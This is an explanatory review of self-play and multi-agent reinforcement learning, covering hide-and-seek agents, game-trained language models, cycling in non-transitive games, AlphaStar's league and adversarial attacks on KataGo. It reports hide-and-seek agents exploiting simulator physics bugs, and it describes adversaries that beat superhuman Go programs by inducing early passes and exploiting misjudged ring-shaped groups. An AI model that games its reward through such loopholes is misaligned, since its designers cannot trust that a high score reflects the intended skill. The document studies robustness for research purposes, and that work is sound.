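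The researchers tested for passing by staging a scene in which one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. After 5 billion steps of training, the agent always tried to dribble through, but after 80 billion it looked to pass. With the left and right trials combined, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51.

In ordinary matches, agents did not pass more often overall, but passes of more than 10 metres rose until they were as common as interceptions over the same distance. In another test, the researchers replaced the teammate's position in an agent's input with a made-up one. This increasingly changed the agent's choice of action as training went on, which is consistent with real coordination.

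### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described agents that learned teamwork without selection or evolved rewards. They trained the agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers for 240 time steps. During the first 96 steps, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received a reward. After that, the hiders received a reward of +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside the arena received −10. Nothing in the reward referred to boxes or ramps.

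The agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it. Each agent received the positions and speeds of whatever was in its field of view. Its neural network used attention, which weighs how relevant each object is, so it could handle any number of boxes and players. All agents shared one set of parameters, but each acted on its own observations. During training, a second network, which estimated future reward, had access to the entire arena. When this network lacked that access, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past the third of the stages described below.

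| Stage | Who adapts | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on |
| 2 | Hiders | Lock boxes together, or against walls, to make a shelter | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
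| 5 | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter | 458 million |

The figures are approximate, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Anyone who stopped the run at 300 million games would have seen nothing new for the previous 190 million and could reasonably have concluded that the arms race was over.

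The hiders also learned to divide the work, often with each one bringing a box to the building site. This helped, but teams of three locked only 36% more boxes than a single hider did.

#### What the arms race needed

The main runs updated the network on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. In a test of scale, agents trained with this batch size reached the fourth stage after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. Batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more games. OpenAI reports that agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the fourth stage in the allotted number of games. Longer runs might have reached it, so this doesn't establish a minimum scale, but a smaller laboratory running the same experiment would have missed most of the result.

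Variety in the arena mattered as much. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when one hider played one seeker. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, while one-on-one games stopped at two, with hiders carrying boxes around as shields. Hide-and-seek therefore only partly supports the argument by Bansal and colleagues that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment, since the same rules led to much simpler behaviour when the walls were removed.

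Changing the rules could also lead the agents to unexpected strategies. In one variant, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. In another variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food that kept reappearing somewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

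Some tactics relied on loopholes. Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let agents push themselves along while off the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could grip it and move it too. Some hiders fled the arena behind a shield of boxes, and agents also exploited small errors in the simulated physics. Training can't distinguish using a ramp cleverly from exploiting a simulator bug, because both raise the reward.

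#### Competition against curiosity

Another way to get skills without specifying them is intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for novelty. Baker and colleagues tried a simple version that counts the situations an agent has been in and rewards it for reaching rare ones. Agents moved around and shifted boxes a lot when the program counted only box positions, but they moved much less, and hardly shifted the boxes, when it counted everything a hide-and-seek agent can observe. A more advanced method did only slightly better.

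Curiosity therefore produces tool use only if a designer chooses in advance what the agents should be curious about, whereas competition produced it without that guidance. But the comparison is based on how far things moved, which is a rough measure of skill, and the claim that hide-and-seek leads to behaviour more relevant to humans rests on the researchers' impression of what they watched.

### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

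An arms race doesn't require a reward or any learning by individuals. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. Agents had to collect water, energy and biomass to stay alive. An agent with enough of these could produce a child, whose network was a copy of the parent's with random changes. Behaviour changed only through these random changes and through which agents lived long enough to reproduce.

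In a world with sea on one side and dry land on the other, agents that wandered ashore often failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one run where the agents had no sense of direction, this gradually drained the sea of biomass until the whole population went extinct after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run, the agents had a compass. After about 150,000 steps, some began to walk inland, collect the biomass of the dead and return to the water, and by 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach. This opportunity existed only because earlier agents had failed to return, so the population changed its own task without agents having to fight each other.

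The researchers ran each setting four times. Agents with a compass learned to "mine" the land in every run on maps of 256 × 256 cells or larger. On smaller maps the behaviour was less reliable and extinction more common. One plausible reason is that the largest map started with 32,768 agents and the smallest with 128. A larger population gives useful mutations far more chances to appear and is less likely to die out through bad luck.

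The agents could also attack each other and eat what the victim was carrying. Agents with vision attacked fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed the victim. Their populations were larger and steadier than those of blind agents. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialised predation. The evidence for predation is weaker than the evidence for mining, because blind agents on large maps sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently when they bunched together.

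### One niche or general skill?

The computer scientist Marc Toussaint told Quanta Magazine that evolution can fit an animal to one niche, but that humans and other higher animals can also handle situations they have never met. He asked which of these kinds of ability such experiments are meant to produce. A hider trained over 458 million games could be excellent in its own arena but useless anywhere else.

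Simulated sumo robots provide some evidence that skills learned against an opponent carry over to new conditions. Bansal and colleagues exposed one to a simulated wind it had never met in training. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a robot trained alone to walk lasted 179. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. But wind is similar to the pushes a sumo robot faces in training, and the walker had never had to withstand a push.

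Baker and colleagues ran a harder test. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek, agents trained by curiosity and untrained networks, gave all of them further training on five new tasks in the same simulated world, and compared how they did:

| New task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
| Find the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both others |
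| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Keep count of boxes that move out of sight | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained networks, but slower to learn |

The last row is striking because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters, yet they had no advantage at building one when the task was presented differently. This may be partly because the test reset the final layer of each network, which could have erased some of the skill. Baker and colleagues think the agents carried over ways of perceiving the arena but not what they had learned to do in it. Tests of agents from different stages fit this explanation. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first at returning to the start. On the two building tasks, agents from the first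 stage did about as well as later ones, even though they had not yet learned to use any tool.

Toussaint's niche is therefore a fair description of what hide-and-seek produced. The trained agents coped with slightly more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had seen in training, but this was only a small change from the training arena.

### Language models that play games to learn reasoning

A language model makes a better test case because researchers can test it on problems unrelated to the game without training it further. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker), and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then its move, and the only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

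One seat in a game can have an advantage over the other, so the researchers kept a running average *b* of the results for each game and seat, and trained on *R* − *b*, where *R* is the result of a single game. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The average for that seat is 0.4, so a win counts for only 0.6, while a loss counts for −1.4. Without this correction, the models developed an unwanted emergent trait of not reasoning. Their written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

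With the correction, the models improved on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning that don't involve playing games. The table gives average scores in percent, and its middle column is for models that instead imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
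| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, with little or no training in following instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already been trained further and gained 2 points or less. Some of the large gains may therefore come from habits that ordinary training also teaches, such as working through a problem in writing and answering in the required form. Results on six games, three of them new to the model, also suggest this. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest base model won 18.7% of games before self-play and 59.5% after it. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%.

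#### Which habits carry over

Liu, Yu and colleagues had another language model label the models' reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to maths problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths answers, and pattern searching appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the maths answers. Expected-value calculation, which weighs each outcome by its probability, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the maths answers, presumably because fewer maths problems need it. Over the same training, maths scores rose from 31.2 to 39.6. These frequencies don't show how much of each habit came from the games, since a model may break a maths problem into cases without ever having played poker.

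The better evidence for an arms race comes from experiments that varied the opponent. Models trained against a fixed opponent improved on the reasoning tests at first and then levelled off, while models trained by self-play kept improving. Training against an opponent that moved at random didn't help at all. Liu, Yu and colleagues also report that one model's win rate against its fixed opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, which they interpret as the model exploiting that opponent's weaknesses. But the win rate would also rise if the model were becoming more skilled in general, so the levelling-off in test scores is more convincing evidence.

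Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, raise a version of Toussaint's worry. A reward for winning reinforces "King beats Queen" just as much as "enumerate the cases and compute the expected value", although only the second is any use outside poker. They therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game, and changed the training signal to

*A* = *A*(game) × φ + 0.2ψ

Here *A*(game) is the difference between result and average, as in SPIRAL. The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more abstract reasoning, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning deepens from turn to turn. A win based on card-specific rules of thumb therefore counts for little.

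After training, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, doubled from 10% to 20%, and its score on a programming test rose by 10 points to about 78%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the model went from three right answers to six. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its official code, the trained model scored 45% on another competition, AMC 2023, while the untrained model scored 50%. The SPIRAL paper had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on that test. Gains on small tests evidently depend a good deal on how they are measured. Stratagem also rewards abstract reasoning directly, using grades from GPT-4, so that trait is no longer emergent.

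#### More games, and a larger teacher

The largest gains so far come from *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote new games. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions ever gave different results. With the three games from SPIRAL, this produced 29 families of games in 336 variants. The model being trained first imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself, and then improved through self-play.

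On 13 reasoning tests, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. Imitation raised scores in logical reasoning by 28.5 points, tracking of positions and objects by 18.9, mathematics by 13.2 and knowledge by 6.7. Self-play raised logical reasoning by another 6.5 points. The gains were largest in the skills that the games exercise most, but extended to mathematics and knowledge.

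Most of GameSmith's 19.4-point gain came from a small model imitating a larger one's games. Self-play added only 2.4 points, and between 0.3 and 2.8 on three other models. These small gains are not evidence that self-play hardly matters, because imitation came first and had already produced the easier gains. In SPIRAL, where each method started from the untrained model, self-play did better than imitation.

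Training on games isn't always better than training on ordinary reasoning problems. With the same amount of imitation, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8% with ordinary problems and slightly more, 62.5%, with games. A Mistral model did better with ordinary problems (53.7%) than with games (47.9%). Training on the three SPIRAL games alone left that model at 42.7%, just below its starting score.

These results weaken Toussaint's objection but don't remove it. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which started from random networks, the language models had already been trained on a great deal of human text, which uses terms like cases and probabilities for both poker and algebra. Playing games may have taught them to use abilities they already had more than it gave them new ones.

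The variety of games the agents play also affects how narrow the niche is. When Li and colleagues kept the number of games played constant but drew them from 23 families instead of 4, the average score after imitation rose from 59.1% to 63.5%. Returns seem to diminish beyond about half a dozen families, since the largest gain came between 4 and 8.

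## Why self-play can go in circles, and how varied opponents help

In hide-and-seek, agents kept their old skills as they learned new ones. Hiders still built shelters after learning to lock the ramps. But an arms race can make agents lose a skill once their current opponents stop exploiting its absence, and learn it again later. Whether training leads to lasting progress depends on the game and on which opponents the agents meet.

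### Games without a best strategy

A game is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. Suppose an agent starts out always playing rock and trains against its latest copy. It learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first.

Most games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's losses to some opponents exactly cancel its wins against others. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that any two-player game is the sum of these two parts if both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. Self-play works well when an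 agent that beats its previous version also beats all earlier ones, but the cyclic part means it may lose to some of them.

According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, such as chess. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. In games with hidden information, such as poker, self-play can keep cycling.

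### The disc game

Neural networks learn by small steps, not by jumping from rock to paper, but they can go in circles too. Let *f*(*w*, *x*) be the payoff to an agent with parameters *w* against an opponent with parameters *x*. In self-play, both start with the same parameters. Training holds the opponent fixed and moves the agent in the direction that raises its payoff fastest:

d*x*/d*t* = ∇*f*(*w*, *x*) with respect to *w*, taken at *w* = *x*

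The improved agent then becomes the new opponent.

In the disc game, an agent is just a point (*x*₁, *x*₂) inside a disc, and its payoff against an agent at (*y*₁, *y*₂) is

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁

Raising *x*₁ by a small amount changes this payoff by *y*₂ times that amount, and raising *x*₂ changes it by −*y*₁ times that amount. The payoff therefore rises fastest in the direction (*y*₂, −*y*₁). In self-play the opponent is at the same point as the agent, so the agent moves in the direction (*x*₂, −*x*₁). Because this direction is always at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, an agent taking very small steps travels clockwise in a circle around the centre.

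Each step of self-play produces an agent that beats its previous version, but the steps lead in a circle. An agent at (1, 0) moves in the direction (0, −1). After a step of 0.1 it is at (1, −0.1), and its payoff against its old self is 1 × 0 − (−0.1) × 1 = 0.1. On a circle of radius 1, the agent beats the version a quarter-turn behind it by 1, ties with the version half a turn behind, and loses by 1 to the version three quarters of a turn behind. After a full turn it is the same agent it was at the start. The centre of the disc is the Nash equilibrium because it ties with every opponent, but self-play never moves towards it.

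Three agents spaced evenly around the circle beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and self-play passes through all three in turn. If *x*₁ measures a trait, such as how readily an agent attacks, that trait falls from its highest value to its lowest and then rises again, even though the reward and the rules stay the same. In a real game with a strong cyclic part, a trait that researchers find at the end of training may depend largely on when they stopped.

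#### A population can circle too

Training many agents at once does not by itself stop the cycling. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solved the disc game for a population in which each agent trains against all the others. The centre of the population moves in a circle, just as a single agent would. Each agent stays the same distance from that centre, so the population stays diverse as it cycles.

They also solved it for one agent that trains against all its past versions with equal weight, as in fictitious self-play. The agent spirals outwards, turning more and more slowly. Agents further from the centre win and lose by larger amounts, so the latest version becomes easier for the right opponent to exploit. But the saved versions together cover an ever wider range of strategies. Although these solutions hold only until an agent reaches the edge of the disc, they suggest that the useful product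 of training in a cyclic game is a collection of agents rather than the latest agent alone.

### Training against a calculated mixture

Sampling the past equally gives as much weight to a hopeless early version as to a dangerous recent one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more selective method called policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is any training routine that finds a good reply to given opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a standard version, which repeats four steps:

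1. Play all the policies in the population against one another and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each move is to choose a policy, and calculate its Nash equilibrium. This gives every policy a weight.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn according to those weights.
4. Add the new policy to the population and keep the old ones.

If the population starts with only rock, the best reply is paper. Because paper beats rock, the equilibrium of the two puts all the weight on paper, so the next policy added is scissors. With all three in the population, each gets a weight of one third, and no reply can beat that mixture on average. The process stops and keeps all three, whereas simple self-play would return to rock and discard the others. Sampling past policies equally takes longer to add scissors. The best reply to one rock and one paper is a second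 paper, and scissors becomes the best reply only when there are more than two papers for every rock.

The method can also stop too early. In the disc game, any rock-paper-scissors trio around the centre already has an unbeatable mixture, even if all three agents win only narrowly. To address this, Balduzzi and colleagues introduced a variant that takes each policy with positive weight in the mixture and trains it only against opponents it beats or ties with. Training rock against paper makes it more like scissors, so if all three agents train against the opponents that beat them, they drift towards the centre and become more alike. Training rock against scissors pushes it outwards and makes it a more decisive rock.

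Balduzzi and colleagues compared these methods in two games with strong cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas. The larger stake wins each area, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The new variant did best in both games. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final agent. When they counted every agent self-play had produced, it still came last in the other game, but in Blotto it slightly beat both equal sampling and the standard equilibrium method. This suggests that self-play had found many of the useful strategies in Blotto and that much of its poor result came from discarding them.

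Lanctot and colleagues found that the method also made agents depend less on the partners they had trained with. Researchers are still developing variants, such as the one in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system that uses varied opponents to combat cycling is AlphaStar, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies in real time and can see only part of the map. Attacking early can beat an opponent who invests in the economy but fail against one who builds defences.

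DeepMind first trained agents to imitate human games, then trained them further by reinforcement learning in a league. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three groups of learners with different opponents:

| Learner | Opponents | What it contributes |
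|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Themselves and all frozen players | Strong play against everyone |
| Main exploiters | The main agents | Weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiters | All frozen players | Weaknesses shared across the league |

An exploiter only needs to find one attack that the main agents can't handle; it doesn't have to be good all round. Its frozen copy stays in the league, so the main agents have to learn a defence. The training program can then reset the exploiter to the original human-imitating agent, so that it searches afresh and may find another weakness.

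Prioritised matching makes an agent play more often against the frozen players it still tends to lose to. One such rule weights each opponent by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the agent's chance of winning. An opponent that the agent beats half the time then comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. If the agent forgets how to beat an old opponent, *p* falls and that opponent returns more often, without anyone having to specify which skill was lost.

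Google DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races. The ranking alone doesn't show how much the league contributed, because AlphaStar also learned from human games.

### Why cycles matter most at middling skill

Starting from human games may have made the cycling problem easier. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the strategies in games people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top. Its height represents general skill, and its width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. Few strategies are almost perfect and few lose to everyone, but many are mediocre. Two average players may have opposite habits that each fail against a different style, while experts have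 fewer such weaknesses.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long cycles exist in many games by treating moves as messages. If each player can send *n* bits of information through their moves while both a win and a loss remain possible, then 2ⁿ strategies can each have a number, with a table listing which should beat which. The players announce their numbers through their opening moves, look up the result, and play to produce it. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

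The proof doesn't show that training gets stuck in these cycles, because no sensible player would lose on purpose because of a number announced in the opening. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 strategies for each of several games to look for the shape directly. Most came from standard search programs set to different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They calculated the Nash equilibrium of all the strategies, set aside those with positive weight as the top layer, and repeated this on the rest. The layers were widest at middling skill in all the real-world games they studied, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. For StarCraft II they used agents from AlphaStar's training, which are a less independent sample.

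They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. Each simulation began with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest strategy with one that beat the current population on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest strategy that qualified. Small populations went in circles, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment on real-world games. One agent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population was large enough in the disc game because it has no higher level to reach.

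A varied population therefore helps most when it covers the styles at its current level, because a newcomer that beats them all must be better in a more general way. Agents that start from human games begin above the level with the most styles, so they need fewer opponents to make progress. But nobody can know the critical population size without working through the entire game, so this account helps explain why large leagues can work but is less useful for deciding how large to make one.

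### Do separate runs end up with the same traits?

If there are only a few strong strategies, separate training runs should become more alike as they improve. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a warrior can crash its opponents by overwriting their code, and the last one running wins.

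Each run started with one warrior. In every round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and altered programs, and the system searched for one that did best in a battle with all the earlier winners. That program joined the opponents for the next round. Within each round, the search kept the best program for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. When the researchers removed this protection for variety, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

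Training against one fixed opponent produced narrow specialists. The researchers evolved a separate program to beat each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, these programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors, but each one did so against only 27.9% on average. Evolved warriors did better against human warriors they had not faced in training over successive rounds against changing opponents.

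Kumar and colleagues made 96 runs from different starting warriors and found that the runs did converge, but only partly:

- In behaviour, they became more alike. The researchers described each warrior by its scores against 317 human warriors, and these profiles varied less between runs in later rounds.
- In code, they did not. A numerical measure of how much the programs' text differed stayed about the same.

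The convergence in behaviour was weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and on the fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a run, behaviour also changed less from round to round, but this is partly a result of the method, since one new opponent matters less when there are already nine others. This doesn't explain why runs with different starting points became more alike, so that result is better evidence that Core War favours a general-purpose style. We could expect warriors in a new run to fight somewhat like those in earlier runs, but not to have code that works in a similar way.

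Kumar and colleagues also measured cycling by counting sets of three winners in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. The number of these sets fell by 77% when each new warrior trained against the ten previous winners instead of just the latest. Yet average performance against unfamiliar human-written warriors rose even when training used only the latest winner. Cycling and general improvement can therefore occur together, as the division into transitive and cyclic parts implies.

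### Which differences between opponents count

Opponents can behave differently and still pose much the same challenge. Two cats in a cat-and-mouse game, for example, may move differently but find the same mice easy or hard to catch. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing opponents in a cat-and-mouse game, Pong, and a game of pursuers and evaders. An existing method chose opponents that behaved differently from one another. The new method ran a tournament and grouped candidates by how their results ranked the players on the other side. Choosing opponents with the help of tournament results produced better and more diverse strategies.

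The opposite case is an opponent that shares the agent's own model. Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, evolved chess agents with two parts. A fixed neural network proposed moves, and a set of small evolving networks changed how likely the agent was to choose each one. Populations of 20 agents played against a fixed chess engine, and the better half survived each generation. The trait studied was how often an agent departed from its network's first choice.

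In four experiments, the opponent used the same model as the agent's fixed network, Maia2, which predicts human moves at a chosen playing strength. In three of them the trait disappeared:

| Agent's Maia2 rating | Opponent | Agreement with the network's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | Maia2, 1600 | 100% by generation 7 |
| 1400 | Maia2, 1600 | 100% by generation 8 |
| 1400 | Maia2, 1400 | 100% by generation 13 |
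| 1400 | Maia2, 1100 | 50% throughout |
| 1600 | Stockfish, about 1600 | 30.7% after 20 generations |

The fourth experiment doesn't show a trait disappearing, because agreement stayed at 50%. Resendez Prado still counts it as another case of agents erasing their own traits, because the evolved networks added nothing to performance.

The comparison between Maia2 and Stockfish, a different chess engine, is informative because the agent's own network and the opponent's approximate strength were the same in both cases. The result is still partly due to the scoring rule. Agreement with the fixed network made up 60% of fitness, so selection directly rewarded agents for giving up their differences from it. The same rule applied against Stockfish, so it can't explain why agreement stayed low there, but the trait might have survived against Maia2 if agents had been rewarded only for winning. Resendez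 Prado tried giving agreement less weight, but only in experiments where the opponent used a different model.

The paper predicts that self-play may suppress diversity in general, but its experiments don't test this because the opponents were fixed engines that never learned. Using a different opponent also didn't guarantee variety between runs, since the three Stockfish runs all ended with agreement between 29% and 32%. In ten other runs, with a different move-predicting network and a Maia2 opponent, agreement ranged from 32% to 54%. Two contrasting agents from those ten runs chose different moves in about five of eight test positions.

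## Why agents trained together do badly with strangers

A league protects an agent only against the styles of play in that league. Training raises an agent's average reward over the games it plays, so very rare situations have almost no influence on its policy. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that always loses the game, in a situation that arises in one of every 100,000 games of self-play. Correcting the mistake would raise the agent's win rate by 0.001 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from random variation in the results. But the agent would lose every game against an opponent that always creates that situation.

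Even agents trained to cooperate can fail to work together if they were trained separately, because each has learned habits that suit only its own training partners.

### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

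In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and learned only from its own moves. It could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

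They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. KataGo badly misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. The new adversary used 14% of KataGo's training computation and also beat the unpatched program:

| KataGo's search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
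| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but more search isn't a practical fix, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. The spinning-top account of games predicts few such cycles near the top of the skill range, but this one includes a player far above human level. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

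Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

#### Why self-play left the gap

The proof that self-play converges in games like Go assumes an idealised learner, but a real network trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Both copies of the network also share this weakness, so neither tends to steer the game towards such groups.

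*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) points to a related problem that Trudeau and Bowling identified. Self-play that always starts from the opening position can give agents too little training on important positions deep in the game.

#### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions that contained the weakness, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This seemed to work at first, as the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

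Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. Each time, they trained an adversary specifically against the repaired program:

| Repair | Games the adversary won at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

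In the alternating method, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds but still lost to new variants of the same attack, which to a human player look nearly identical to the earlier ones. One adversary that had never met the intermediate versions of KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the repair made attacks harder. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

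KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from local patterns, learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. The transformer program failed too, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

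*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 games. However, this result concerns known attacks, and KataGo's own fix had also worked well against the known adversary until that adversary resumed training.

According to KataGo's training log, its self-play switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The log has no record of a test against adversaries. Greater strength alone gives little reason to think the weakness has gone, since the earlier versions were already superhuman when they lost to them.

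The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July. This result has little bearing on why agents trained together do badly with strangers. Shin had a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and he won that game through calm territorial play.

Both groups of researchers suggest training against a population of strategies, as in AlphaStar's league, but neither tried it in Go.

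### How a private code forms

Strangers can do just as badly in a cooperative game, where no opponent is trying to exploit them. In a two-player signalling game, for example, the sender sees whether a card is red or blue and then either beeps or flashes a light. The receiver guesses the colour, and both earn 1 if the guess is right. Two codes work perfectly: a beep can mean red and a flash blue, or the other way round.

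Let *p* be the probability that the sender uses the first code, and *q* the probability that the receiver does. Their expected reward is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

As the sender raises *p*, the reward changes at a rate of 2*q* − 1. At *q* = 0.5, the sender gains nothing by changing *p*. But if *q* drifts to 0.51 by chance, the rate becomes 0.02, so training raises *p*. A higher *p* then gives the receiver a reason to raise *q*. The pair ends up with a perfect code, but which code they learn depends on a small accident early in training.

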